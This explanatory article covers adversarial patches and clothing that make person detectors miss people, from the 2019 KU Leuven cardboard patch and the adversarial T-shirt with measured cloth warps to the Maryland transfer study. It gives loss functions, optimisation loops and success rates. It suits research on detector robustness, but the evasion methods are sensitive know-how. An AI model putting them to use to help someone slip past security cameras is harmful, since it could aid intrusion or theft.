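# Adversarial clothing and wearables that evade person detection

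## How person detectors work and how a printed pattern defeats them

Adversarial clothing has a printed or specially made pattern that causes software to miss the person wearing it. A human viewer still sees the wearer, whose top is often conspicuous. The software, called a person detector, draws a box around each person in a photograph or video frame and gives each box a confidence score. Shops use these detectors to count customers, security firms use them to trigger intruder alarms, and carmakers use them to spot pedestrians.

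The clothing grew out of research on adversarial examples. In 2014, researchers showed that calculated pixel changes too faint for a person to notice could make an image classifier, a program that assigns a label to a whole picture, give the wrong label. Such faint changes are often lost when the image is printed and then photographed. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) explains that an attack on real objects needs a much stronger pattern because the camera has to pick it up despite changes in light and shape. Researchers therefore turned to bold, visible images. An adversarial pattern is any image computed to make a model err, in this case to make a detector miss a person. A pattern confined to one area, such as the front of a shirt, is a patch, and one that covers the whole garment is an all-over texture.

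In 2019, three researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, made the first patch for hiding people from detectors. It was a printed square about 40 cm across, held in front of the body on a piece of cardboard. Shirts with such patches followed within the year, and most adversarial clothing since then is based on the same method.

### From image to boxes

The KU Leuven patch targeted a detector from the YOLO family. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) describes the original version, which is still the easiest to follow. It resizes the image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. For each cell, a neural network outputs two candidate boxes, 98 in all. Each box comes with a number that combines the estimated chance that it contains an object with an estimate of how tightly it fits. For each cell, the network also estimates how likely an object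 there, if there is one, is to be a person, a dog, a bicycle and so on. The program multiplies the box's number by the cell's probability for "person" to get the box's "person" score.

Most of the 98 boxes are useless, so the program discards every box whose score falls below a confidence threshold set by whoever runs the system. A lower threshold catches more real people but also mistakes more objects, such as coat stands, for people.

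Several surviving boxes may surround the same person. Most detectors merge them with a rule called non-maximum suppression, which depends on a measure of overlap, intersection over union (IoU): the area two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1 and separate boxes an IoU of 0. Chakrabarty (2026), in *YOLO26*, writes the rule as

$$s_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } \mathrm{IoU}(M, b_i) < N_t \\ 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{IoU}(M, b_i) \ge N_t \end{cases}$$

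where $M$ is the box with the highest score, $b_i$ is another box with score $s_i$, and $N_t$ is a fixed limit. The program keeps $M$, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats the procedure with whatever remains.

When several boxes surround the same person, the detector keeps the one with the highest score and discards the others as duplicates. Suppose three boxes surround a woman, with scores of 0.82, 0.77 and 0.60. If a pattern on her shirt lowers only the first score to 0.2, the detector keeps the 0.77 box and still reports her. To hide her, the pattern has to push every candidate box around her below the threshold, and modern YOLO models can produce thousands of candidates per image.

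Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) is one of two other detector families that come up in work on adversarial clothing. It works in two stages. A first network proposes regions that might contain an object of any kind and gives each an "objectness" score, and a second network classifies the proposals and adjusts their edges. Its larger version ran at 5 frames per second on the hardware of the time, compared with 45 for YOLO.

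The other family of detectors uses transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first of these, DETR. It outputs a fixed number of predictions, many more than the objects in a typical picture, and each one is either a box with a class or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, and any other prediction is penalised unless it is "no object". This teaches the network to avoid duplicates, so DETR needs no merging step.

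YOLO has since moved the same way. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that by default returns at most 300 detections per image without merging. An optional second path still produces 8,400 candidates and merges them, which is slightly more accurate. Ultralytics, the company behind this version, calls YOLO the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. This is a vendor's claim about its own products, but it helps explain why so many patterns target YOLO.

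### The cardboard patch from KU Leuven

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, set out to hide people from YOLOv2, a 2016 model. Earlier patches for detectors had mostly gone on stop signs, which all look alike. People vary in build, pose and dress, and there is no fixed spot on a person for a patch. The researchers dealt with this by computing one patch over many photographs of different people, in a loop:

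1. Run YOLOv2 over a collection of photographs and keep the boxes it draws around people. Nobody has to label the pictures by hand.
2. Paste the current patch onto each person, at the centre of the box, after small random changes to its size, tilt, brightness and contrast, plus some random noise. At the start the patch is just random colours.
3. Run the detector on the patched pictures and read off the highest remaining score.
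4. Calculate backwards through the network, pixel by pixel, which change of colour in the patch would lower that score.
5. Shift the patch's colours slightly in that direction and go back to step 2.

The calculation in step 4 is the same one engineers use to train a neural network, but here the detector's weights stay fixed and only the picture changes.

Left to itself, the loop could produce a speckle of colours that no printer can reproduce. The researchers therefore minimised a sum of three terms, called the loss:

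$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

The last term, $L_{obj}$, is the detection score from step 3. It is the maximum over all the boxes, so the loop always works to lower the score of the highest-scoring box. Once that score drops below another box's, the loop starts lowering the other box's score, as the merging rule requires.

The printability term compares each pixel $p$ of the patch $P$ with a set $C$ of colours that a common printer can produce, and adds up the distances to the nearest one:

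$$L_{nps} = \sum_{p \in P} \min_{c \in C} |p - c|$$

The smoothness term adds up the differences between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right:

$$L_{tv} = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \sqrt{v^2 + h^2}$$

where $v$ is the difference in colour between a pixel and the one below it, and $h$ is the difference between that pixel and the one to its right.

The smoothness term is zero for a patch of one flat colour and very high for a patch of random dots. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much hiding power the designer gives up to make the image printable and smooth. The KU Leuven group found its values by trial and error.

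YOLOv2 gives each box an object score and a set of class scores. The group tried patches that lowered the object score, the "person" score, or the product of the two. Lowering the "person" score tended to make the detector assign people to another class. One patch designed to lower the product resembled a teddy bear, both to the detector and to the human eye, because "teddy bear" was one of the detector's classes. Such a patch is less useful against a detector without that class.

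The test used photographs from INRIA, a French research institute, most showing pedestrians at full length. The group pasted each finished patch onto the people in the photographs, with the same random changes as before, and set the confidence threshold at 0.4.

| Patch pasted on each person | People still detected | People missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Random noise | 87.14% | 12.86% |
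| Computed to lower the person score | 77.58% | 22.42% |
| Computed to lower the product of both scores | 39.31% | 60.69% |
| Computed to lower the object score | 26.46% | 73.54% |

The first row is 100% by construction because the researchers treated YOLOv2's own boxes on the clean pictures as the correct answers. The noise row shows that covering part of someone with a meaningless square of the same size already hid about one person in eight, so the best pattern added roughly 61 percentage points to that effect. In clothing tests, a control garment, which is an ordinary plain or random-patterned garment worn under the same conditions, serves the same purpose as the noise patch.

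These numbers come from a digital test, in which software pastes the pattern into existing images. In a physical test, someone wears or carries a real print in front of a camera. Thys and colleagues filmed a printed patch and reported that it worked quite well, but they gave no count of frames. They also found that the person carrying the patch had to hold it in the right place. Most failures in the digital test involved a patch away from the centre of the body, which is unsurprising because the loop had only placed it at the centre.

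YOLOv2 is now ten years old, but in digital tests the same method still works against newer detectors. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, reused the printability and smoothness terms with small changes and computed new patches against current models. The patches defeated YOLO11s in 78.3% of the test images that counted, YOLO26s in 65.3% and RT-DETRv2, a fast descendant of DETR, in 61.9%. YOLO26s was somewhat harder to defeat than YOLO11s, although it might have been expected to be easier because it learns to give each person a single box and so leaves fewer duplicates to suppress. The two models also differ in other ways.

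### Random changes, access and transfer

The random changes in step 2 are a simple form of a technique that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, named expectation over transformation. A pattern computed for one exact view tends to stop working when the camera moves slightly. The remedy is to optimise the pattern for its average effect over many random changes in size, angle, light and shape. For a patch on a person, the goal becomes

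$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\max_k s_k\big(x \oplus t(P)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a photograph drawn at random, $t$ is a random change to the patch, $\oplus$ stands for pasting it on, and $s_k$ is the score of the $k$-th candidate box. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. In practice, the computer estimates this average from a fresh handful of photographs and changes at every step.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with surface colours designed to make a classifier label it a rifle. They computed the colours across simulated variations in viewpoint, lighting, camera noise and printing error. Of 100 photographs taken from many angles, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, gave 16 another wrong label, and labelled 2 correctly.

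In general, the wider the range of conditions a pattern is designed for, the more strongly it has to change the object's surface, which is probably part of why adversarial garments are so conspicuous. The pattern may still fail outside that range. The KU Leuven optimization loop tilted its patch by up to 20 degrees and never bent it, which is enough for cardboard but not for a shirt, where the print wrinkles and stretches with the body.

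Step 4 of the loop requires the detector's internal weights, so the designer must have a copy of the model. Researchers call this a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the designer has no access to the inner workings of the detector on which the pattern is tested. A person walking past a shop camera nearly always faces the black-box case, because the shop does not publish which model it runs.

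One way to design a patch without the detector's weights is to query the detector, if it is reachable, and observe how its output changes. PatchBandit, the method in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), tries different positions, textures and sizes for a patch and keeps what lowers the returned score. It suppressed the detector's top class on 77.5% of images, with a median of 49 queries. But it fits the patch to a specific image, and the pattern on a printed shirt cannot change from one frame to the next.

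The other way is to compute the pattern on a detector the designer does have and hope that it also works on the one behind the camera. Success against a detector not used to make the pattern is called transfer, and for clothing it matters more than almost anything else. Thys and colleagues reported that their cardboard patches did not transfer well to quite different designs such as Faster R-CNN. They suggested computing a pattern against several detectors at once. Soon afterwards, a group at the University of Maryland measured transfer in detail.

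### Attack success rate depends on the threshold

Most studies of adversarial clothing report an attack success rate (ASR), roughly the share of test images or frames in which the detector misses the wearer. Wei and colleagues' definition counts only people the detector found before the attack. By that definition, the best cardboard patch had an ASR of 73.54%.

The number means little without the confidence threshold. Take an invented example in which someone walks past a camera in an adversarial shirt, and the detector's highest score for that person in ten frames is

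0.08, 0.19, 0.28, 0.31, 0.36, 0.41, 0.44, 0.47, 0.62, 0.74.

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector discards the box in eight frames, and the ASR is 80%. With the same shirt and footage, the same detector discards the box in only two frames at a threshold of 0.25, and the ASR is 20%. Suppose the same person repeats the walk in a plain shirt, and the detector's score is 0.46 in one frame and above 0.7 in the other nine. At 0.5, the plain shirt has an ASR of 10% even without a pattern, so the pattern accounts for 70 of the 80 points. At 0.25, the plain shirt's ASR is zero.

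Real detectors show the same effect. Liang and colleagues evaluated their patches at several thresholds on one set of 331 photographs:

| Confidence threshold | YOLO11s | YOLO26s | RT-DETRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.2% | 40.7% | 34.7% |
| 0.25 | 73.1% | 56.7% | 49.8% |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 65.3% | 61.9% |
| 0.7 | 83.8% | 67.9% | 68.6% |

The patch's success rate varied much more with the threshold against Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt names. Against its smallest version, the patch succeeded in 4.5% of cases at a threshold of 0.1 and in 81.2% at 0.4. A tester could therefore make the same pattern look effective or useless just by choosing the threshold.

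Studies differ in how they define a successful attack as well as in the thresholds they use. Liang and colleagues count a success only on images where the detector still finds the person behind a plain grey square of the same size, which removes the effect of simply covering someone up. They also count a box in the wrong place as a miss. This hardly affects the results for the two YOLO models, which drew no box at all in more than nine out of ten failures. It matters much more for some vision-language models, which answer a written request with box coordinates. Three of the five in the study almost always gave a box, but put it in the wrong place when the patch worked. A misplaced box is a serious fault in a robot steering around people, but it helps a burglar less, because an alarm triggered by any person detected in the frame would still go off.

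Other studies do not report ASR. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), for example, reports average precision, which summarises a detector's hits and false alarms across all thresholds. A fall in average precision does not convert into a share of missed frames, so the two kinds of result cannot be ranked together.

### Four tasks, and a camera that keeps recording

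Person detection is a different task from facial recognition, though news reports and advertisements often describe adversarial clothing as protection against "facial recognition". A person detector detects whether and where people are present, but not who they are. A face detector, usually a separate model, draws boxes around faces. Facial recognition then compares a face with stored ones to identify the person.

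An attack on one of these does not automatically affect the others. In their survey, Wei and colleagues list clothing among the attacks on person detection, while the attacks on face recognition use things worn on or near the face, such as eyeglasses with printed frames. A patterned shirt leaves the face bare, and no term in the KU Leuven loss involves a face model, so there is no reason to expect the pattern to disturb one. The exception is a system that searches for faces only inside the boxes from a person detector, because if the detector misses a person, the system never examines that person's face.

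Tracking means following the same person from frame to frame. Adžemović (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking*, describes it as detecting objects and linking the detections that belong to the same one, and notes that the dominant approach still runs a detector on each frame first. Whether a shirt that defeats the detector also defeats the tracker depends on how the tracker handles low-confidence boxes.

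ByteTrack, a well-known tracker (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021), uses the low-scoring boxes that other trackers throw away. It first matches high-scoring boxes, by default those above 0.6, to the people it is already following. It then checks whether any low-scoring box lies where an unmatched person should be, based on their earlier movement. If nothing fits, it holds the lost track for 30 frames, about a second of ordinary video, in case the person reappears. Only a high-scoring box can start a new track.

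This kind of tracker never starts a track for a wearer whose score stays at or below 0.6. But in the invented walk above, two of the ten frames scored 0.62 and 0.74, and either is enough to start a track. After that, a box scoring 0.3 in the right place can keep the track going. A shirt with an ASR of 80% at a threshold of 0.5 may therefore do very little against such a tracker, and an ASR counted over separate frames will not show that.

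The pattern changes one detector's output, but the camera still records the wearer. In the demonstration picture from Thys and colleagues, the detector finds the person without a patch and misses the one holding it, though both are in plain view. A guard watching the screen would see them both. So would an investigator reviewing the footage later, who could also run it through a different detector, or through the same one at a lower threshold. For YOLO26s, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 cut the patch's success rate from 65.3% to 40.7%.

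## The adversarial T-shirt of 2019: designing for cloth that bends

Unlike KU Leuven's cardboard patch, a shirt doesn't stay flat in front of the camera. Later in 2019, a group from Northeastern University, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and MIT measured how much this matters. They ran the KU Leuven code on their own videos, printed the resulting patch on a white T-shirt and filmed people walking in it. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in only 18% of the frames, compared with 57% for a pattern the group designed for cloth that bends.

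The group first described the shirt in a preprint, *Evading Real-Time Person Detectors by Adversarial T-shirt* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019). A revised version with new tests, *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, followed in 2020. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below come from the revised version.

A camera may see a piece of cardboard as larger, smaller, turned or slanted, but each of these changes affects the whole picture in the same way. These are affine changes, which keep straight lines straight, parallel lines parallel, and the midpoint between two spots at the midpoint. Viewing the cardboard at a steep angle adds perspective, which makes parallel lines converge but still keeps straight lines straight.

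Cloth follows none of these rules. When someone in a T-shirt takes a step, one part of the print may slide down while the parts beside it ride up, turning a straight stripe wavy, and the waves keep shifting. None of the random changes in the KU Leuven loop produces a wavy stripe, so nothing in the loop favored a pattern that still works when wrinkled.

### Filming a checkerboard

To find out how a shirt really bends, Xu and colleagues printed a checkerboard on one and filmed people moving in it. Engineers use checkerboards to calibrate cameras because software can locate the corners of the squares very precisely. On a shirt, each corner also marks the same spot of cloth in every frame. This board had 8 by 16 corners, 128 in all. For any two frames, the group then did the following:

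1. Mark the four outer corners of the print area by hand in both frames.
2. Calculate the perspective change that carries the four marks in one frame onto the four in the other. This step lines up the two print areas.
3. Let the software find the checkerboard corners in both frames, and pair each corner with the nearest one in the other frame, as long as the two are close enough. The software sometimes misses a corner, so pairing them by simply counting along the rows could go wrong.
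4. Fit a smooth warp that carries every corner in the first frame to its partner in the second.

Repeating this over many frames produced a library of warps, each recording how a real shirt changed shape between two moments.

### The thin plate spline

The warp in step 4 is a thin plate spline (TPS). Bookstein (1989) applied the method to the shapes of living things and explained it in *Principal Warps* with the physical comparison that gives it its name. A thin, flat sheet of steel is pinned above its original level at some points and below it at others. It settles into the shape that needs the least bending, which determines its height between the pins. Warping a picture takes two such imaginary sheets. The height of one at each point gives the distance that point moves horizontally, and the height of the other gives the distance it moves vertically.

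For a point $p$ with coordinates $x$ and $y$, the movement in one direction is

$$\Delta(p) = \underbrace{a_0 + a_1 x + a_2 y}_{\text{affine part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\, U(\lVert p_i - p \rVert)}_{\text{bending part}}, \qquad U(r) = r^2 \log r$$

where $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the control points, here the checkerboard corners, and $U(0)$ counts as 0. The three numbers $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ shift, stretch and slant the picture as a whole. On the steel sheet they correspond to lifting and tilting, which take no bending. Each $c_i$ sets how strongly the sheet bends around one control point.

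Every control point has a known movement, which gives $n$ equations. There are $n + 3$ unknowns, so the method adds three conditions:

$$\sum_i c_i = 0, \qquad \sum_i c_i x_i = 0, \qquad \sum_i c_i y_i = 0$$

These conditions keep the bending part from growing without limit far from the control points. With all 128 corners, a computer solves 131 linear equations for horizontal movement and another 131 for vertical movement.

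Four points are enough to show how the spline works, as in this example adapted from one of Bookstein's to a shirt. Four spots of cloth each lie 10 cm from the centre of the chest: one above it, one below, one to the left and one to the right. Between two frames, the top and bottom spots move down 2.5 cm while the left and right spots move up 2.5 cm. Nothing moves sideways.

No affine change can do this. The centre of the chest is midway between the top and bottom spots, so an affine change would have to move it down by 2.5 cm. But it is also midway between the left and right spots, so the same change would have to move it up by 2.5 cm. The best affine fit is no movement, which is wrong by 2.5 cm at all four spots.

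For the spline, let one unit be 10 cm. The four movements are then −0.25 for the top and bottom spots and +0.25 for the left and right ones. Because the layout is symmetrical, the affine part is zero and the four coefficients have the same size $c$, with a minus sign for top and bottom and a plus sign for left and right. Neighbouring spots are $\sqrt{2}$ units apart and opposite spots are 2 units apart. With natural logarithms, $U(\sqrt{2}) = 0.693$ and $U(2) = 2.773$, so the equation for the top spot is

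$$2 \times 0.693\,c - 2.773\,c = -0.25$$

and $c$ is about 0.180. (Bookstein uses $\log r^2$ in place of $\log r$, which halves the coefficients and leaves the warp unchanged.)

The formula gives the movement of every other point on the shirt front. The centre stays where it is, because it lies one unit from all four spots and $U(1) = 0$. A point 5 cm above the centre moves down by about 0.8 cm, and points 5 cm to the left and right of the centre move up by the same amount. A straight horizontal stripe across the chest therefore becomes a shallow curve whose ends are 2.5 cm higher than its middle.

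The spline is the smoothest warp that fits the measured points, so it tends to miss a sharp crease between two checkerboard corners. It also describes a print that stays fully visible, whereas a loose shirt folds over itself and hides part of the print. Bookstein noted that the mapping is well behaved only if it does not fold over itself, which was no problem for biological shapes.

### Computing a pattern that survives the warps

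The rest of the method extends the KU Leuven loop, with video frames in place of photographs and the measured warps added to the random changes. Xu and colleagues write the altered frame as

$$x' = t_{env}\Big(A + t\big(B - C + t_{color}(M \circ t_{TPS}(\delta + \mu v))\big)\Big)$$

The pattern is $\delta$, and $\mu v$ is a little random noise. The spline warp $t_{TPS}$ bends the pattern, the mask $M$ confines it to the shirt, and $t_{color}$ imitates the printer and camera. $B$ is the part of the frame showing the person, and $C$ is the area of shirt that the pattern replaces. The transformation $t$ then scales the person and pattern together by a factor between 0.5 and 2, varies their contrast and brightness, and blurs them. Finally, the program adds the background $A$ and varies the brightness of the whole frame. As in any expectation over transformation, the goal is to get a low average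 score over all these changes.

The score is the highest "person" score among the boxes that overlap the wearer. It excludes other boxes because many of the videos show several people, and a pattern on one person's chest is not meant to hide the others. For Faster R-CNN, the group designed the pattern to make the detector classify the boxes as "background".

Printing changes colours, sometimes a great deal. Thys and colleagues had dealt with this by adding a term to the loss that favoured printable colours. Xu and colleagues instead measured the changes. They printed a palette on a T-shirt, photographed it with an iPhone X and compared 960 digital colours with their photographed counterparts. They then fitted a quadratic formula to these pairs to predict how a digital colour will look in a photograph of the cloth. The formula is applied while the pattern is optimised, so the detector is attacked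 with the colours it will receive, and the pattern can use colours that print badly if the change is predictable.

The loss also contains the smoothness term from the KU Leuven patch, with a weight $\lambda$. Xu and colleagues, in the supplement to *Adversarial T-shirt*, compared three weights against YOLOv2:

| Smoothness weight | Digital test | Physical test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 51% |
| 3 | 74% | 57% |
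| 5 | 69% | 55% |

The least smooth pattern did best in the digital test and worst on the shirt, probably because the camera blurs its fine detail. The group chose the middle smoothness weight after seeing both sets of results, so its 57% is the best of three attempts and slightly too high.

### One pattern against two detectors

In digital tests, a pattern computed for either YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN had a success rate of at most 13% against the other detector. The group therefore tried to compute a single pattern that would fool both.

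The simplest way is to lower the average of the two losses. The trouble is that YOLOv2 is easier to defeat. The average can fall a long way through progress against YOLOv2 alone, and the finished pattern then still fails against Faster R-CNN. Xu and colleagues used a min-max formulation instead, which gives more weight to whichever detector the current pattern handles worse:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \phi_i(\delta) \;-\; \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big(w_i - \frac{1}{N}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda\, g(\delta)$$

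Here $\phi_i$ is the average loss against detector $i$, $g$ is the smoothness term, and the weights $w_i$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The inner step maximises the total over the weights, which shifts weight to the detector with the higher loss. The middle term penalises weights that differ from equal shares. With $\gamma = 0$ there is no penalty and all the weight goes to the harder detector, while with a very large $\gamma$ the weights stay equal and the method becomes plain averaging.

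The group set $\gamma$ to 1. With two detectors, the best weight for the one with the higher loss is then one half plus half the difference between the losses, and the other detector gets the remainder. Suppose the loss is 0.8 against Faster R-CNN and 0.3 against YOLOv2. The difference is 0.5, so Faster R-CNN gets a weight of 0.75 and YOLOv2 gets 0.25, and the next change to the pattern is aimed mostly at Faster R-CNN. As the losses get closer, the weights return to one half each.

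| Pattern computed against | Success against YOLOv2 | Success against Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| That detector alone | 74% | 61% |
| Both, by averaging | 60% | 32% |
| Both, by min-max | 53% | 47% |

Min-max raised the weaker of the two results by 15 points and lowered the other by 7. The gain is worth the loss for a wearer who knows that the camera runs one of these two models but not which, though two separate shirts would still do much better. All these figures come from digital tests. For the filmed tests, the group printed patterns computed against one detector at a time. The min-max method also requires the weights of every detector it includes, so its results don't show how well the pattern would work against a third.

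### Walking in front of the camera

The group recorded 40 videos, each 5 to 10 seconds long, of people wearing the checkerboard shirt in an office, a lift, a hallway and the street. The paper's main text describes all 40 as training videos, which would be a problem if the digital test reused any of them. According to the supplement, the group used 30 videos (1,469 frames) to compute the pattern and the other 10 (534 frames) for the digital test. The supplement is probably right, because its frame counts add up to the 2,003 given in the main text.

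For the physical test, the group filmed 24 new videos with 928 frames. Two or three people walked side by side or at different distances from the camera, and one of them wore the printed shirt. Some videos used people and places that did not appear in the training data. Both detectors used a confidence threshold of 0.7. In the digital evaluation, a frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but found the companion in ordinary clothes. This guards against counting frames in which the detector was failing anyway.

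The group compared three patterns on white T-shirts of the same style: the KU Leuven patch, recomputed on the new videos, and its own pattern with and without the spline warps.

| Detector and test | KU Leuven patch | Without spline warps | With spline warps |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, digital | 24% | 48% | 74% |
| YOLOv2, filmed indoors | 19% | 39% | 64% |
| YOLOv2, filmed outdoors | 17% | 36% | 47% |
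| YOLOv2, new people and places | 17% | 34% | 59% |
| YOLOv2, all filmed tests | 18% | 37% | 57% |
| Faster R-CNN, digital | 22% | 34% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN, all filmed tests | 14% | 26% | 47% |

The 59% result for new people and places is perhaps the most encouraging for a would-be wearer. It is only 5 points below the figure for familiar indoor settings, so the pattern was not merely tuned to a few individuals. The drop outdoors is larger. Xu and colleagues attribute it to changes in light and other conditions, but the unfamiliar background may also have contributed, since the supplement lists the test street separately from the two streets in the training videos.

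The October 2019 preprint gave higher figures, 79% in the digital test and 63% in the physical one, against 27% for the KU Leuven patch on a shirt. That physical test used only 10 videos, and the method did not yet include the colour formula. The later figures are lower despite the better method, most likely because the group filmed in more varied settings.

The press reported the earlier figures, and VentureBeat commented that a success rate of 65% is only slightly better than chance. The right baseline is normal clothing, not chance. At a threshold of 0.7, both detectors found more than 97% of people in normal clothing. A shirt with no effect would therefore hide its wearer in fewer than 3% of frames, so the print accounts for nearly all of the 57%.

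### How much of the gain comes from modelling wrinkles

The middle column of the table separates the effect of the warps from that of the group's other changes. In the filmed tests against YOLOv2, the pattern without warps beat the KU Leuven patch by 19 points, and the spline warps added another 20.

That second gain was less steady in a further round of tests against YOLOv2, in which the group filmed five new people with two phones:

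| Filmed situation | Without spline warps | With spline warps |
|---|---|---|
| Crouching | 27% | 53% |
| Sitting | 26% | 32% |
| Running in place | 52% | 63% |
| Busy office | 69% | 73% |
| Parking lot | 53% | 65% |
| Crossroads | 51% | 54% |

The warps helped in every row, by between 3 and 26 points. In the office and at the crossroads, a pattern designed without accounting for wrinkles did almost as well.

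Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) also added spline warps when computing one of the patterns in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, the University of Maryland's study of transfer. That pattern did worse than the one without warps, both printed on a shirt and in digital tests. The researchers suspected that the warps made the optimisation harder.

The two results may be compatible. The Maryland team used random warps that imitated crumpled fabric, whereas Xu and colleagues used warps measured on a moving shirt. Random crumpling probably includes many shapes that a worn shirt never takes, and a pattern that has to survive all of them is weaker than it needs to be. The Maryland team also photographed its shirts, while Xu and colleagues filmed people walking, which wrinkles the cloth more. Neither team compared measured warps with random ones, so this explanation is a guess.

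Later designers have mostly avoided the checkerboard, which takes a special shirt, a film session and hand-marked frames. *DAP* (2023) imitates individual creases with a formula. The program picks a random point on the patch and a direction for the crease, then pushes the pixels along that direction. Pixels on the line of the crease move the full distance, and a pixel at distance $d$ from the line moves by the fraction

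$$1 - \frac{d^2}{\text{width}^2 + \text{height}^2}$$

This takes little computation, but the creases are very soft. On a patch 30 cm square, a pixel 15 cm from the line still moves 87.5% of the full distance, so a single crease is closer to a shift of the whole patch than to a fold.

*Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023) kept the thin plate spline but combined it with 3D models of garments. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) simulated the movement of the cloth itself over entire walking videos.

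### Where the shirt stops working

The shirt has to face the camera. Xu and colleagues found that it worked well up to about 20 degrees and about 4 metres. At 30 degrees the success rate fell sharply because part of the print had turned out of view, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. An arm or hand across the chest can also stop it from working. Security cameras are often mounted high on a wall and film people from many directions, so someone walking through a shop would be outside these limits much of the time. The print also covers only the front, while later all-over designs cover the sides and back as well.

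In the filmed tests, the detector still found the wearer in roughly four frames out of ten, or about 17 of the 39 frames in an average video. A system that counts the people in each frame would produce badly wrong numbers. An intruder alarm that needs only one detection would nearly always go off, unless the detections were concentrated in a few videos.

The threshold of 0.7 also makes the shirt look more effective. It is defensible because the detectors still found nearly everyone in normal clothes, but Thys and colleagues had tested their patch at a lower threshold of 0.4.

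Both detectors were already a few years old in 2019, and Xu and colleagues tested no others. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) at Tsinghua University copied the pattern from the paper and pasted it onto people in the INRIA photographs. YOLOv2's average precision fell from 1.000 to 0.744, compared with 0.963 for random colours and 0.352 for the KU Leuven patch. They attributed the weak result to the fact that Xu and colleagues had computed the pattern on private videos, whereas the KU Leuven patch was computed on INRIA pictures. The colours may be another reason, because Xu and colleagues chose them for how they look after printing, and the pasted copy was never printed.

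Hu and colleagues tested the pattern on real cloth by filming three people turning slowly in a circle, 2 metres from the camera. From the front, the T-shirt pattern hid its wearer more often than a random print did, but its success rate fell as the wearer turned. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) count the T-shirt among attacks made for frontal, street-level views, and argue that its simplified two-dimensional changes often fail when light, viewpoint or posture varies. The sharp drop at 30 degrees and the low figure for sitting fit that criticism.

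## The Maryland cloak study: do patterns work on other detectors?

Xu and colleagues' T-shirt patterns transferred poorly between the two detectors they tested, which is a serious weakness because a wearer may not know which detector a camera uses. In October 2019, the same month as the first T-shirt preprint, Wu and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Facebook AI published a study of this problem. They computed patterns on four detectors, tested them on more than a dozen, and then photographed the most promising on posters, paper dolls and sweatshirts. In digital tests, some patterns worked well on detectors they weren't computed on. On sweatshirts, patterns computed on YOLOv2 hid the wearer from that detector in about half the photographs but did poorly against others.

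### Lowering every candidate score

The method follows the KU Leuven loop, with 10,000 photographs of people from COCO, a large public collection of everyday scenes that developers commonly use to train detectors. The main difference is in the loss. Thys and colleagues lowered only the highest score in each picture. Wu and colleagues lowered every score that came near the detection threshold:

$$L_{obj}(P) = \mathbb{E}\,\sum_i \max\{S_i + 1,\; 0\}^2$$

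Here $P$ is the pattern, $S_i$ is the raw score of candidate box $i$, and a score above 0 counts as a detection. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over photographs and random changes to the pattern. Suppose four candidate boxes around a man have scores of 2, 0.5, −0.5 and −3. They add 9, 2.25, 0.25 and 0 to the loss. The computer therefore pushes the first score down hardest, but it also pushes down the second and third, which would otherwise replace the first as detections. It ignores the fourth because that score is already well below the threshold.

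The four detectors were YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN, R50-C4 and R50-FPN. The two Faster R-CNN versions use the same backbone, the part of a network that turns an image into features such as edges, textures and shapes. R50-C4 proposes objects from features at a single scale, while R50-FPN uses features at several scales.

The group also trained a copy of each detector from scratch, with the same design but different weights. A pattern that relies on quirks of the original weights should fail against this copy.

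### Reading the transfer table

The results are average precision (AP) for people, in percent. A lower number means the pattern hides people better. Each row is a pattern and each column is a detector. Bold marks a detector the group used to compute that row's pattern.

| Pattern computed on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv2, retrained | YOLOv3 | R50-C4 | R50-FPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 63.6 | 62.7 | 81.6 | 78.7 | 82.2 |
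| Plain grey patch | 48.0 | 47.1 | 65.6 | 45.9 | 50.0 |
| YOLOv2 | **10.7** | 7.5 | 18.1 | 21.1 | 21.5 |
| YOLOv3 | 20.0 | 15.9 | **17.8** | 28.3 | 31.5 |
| R50-C4 | 37.9 | 42.6 | 57.6 | **24.5** | 31.4 |
| R50-FPN | 22.6 | 12.9 | 40.2 | 20.9 | **23.5** |
| YOLOv2 and R50-FPN | **17.5** | 11.3 | 39.0 | 20.0 | **23.2** |
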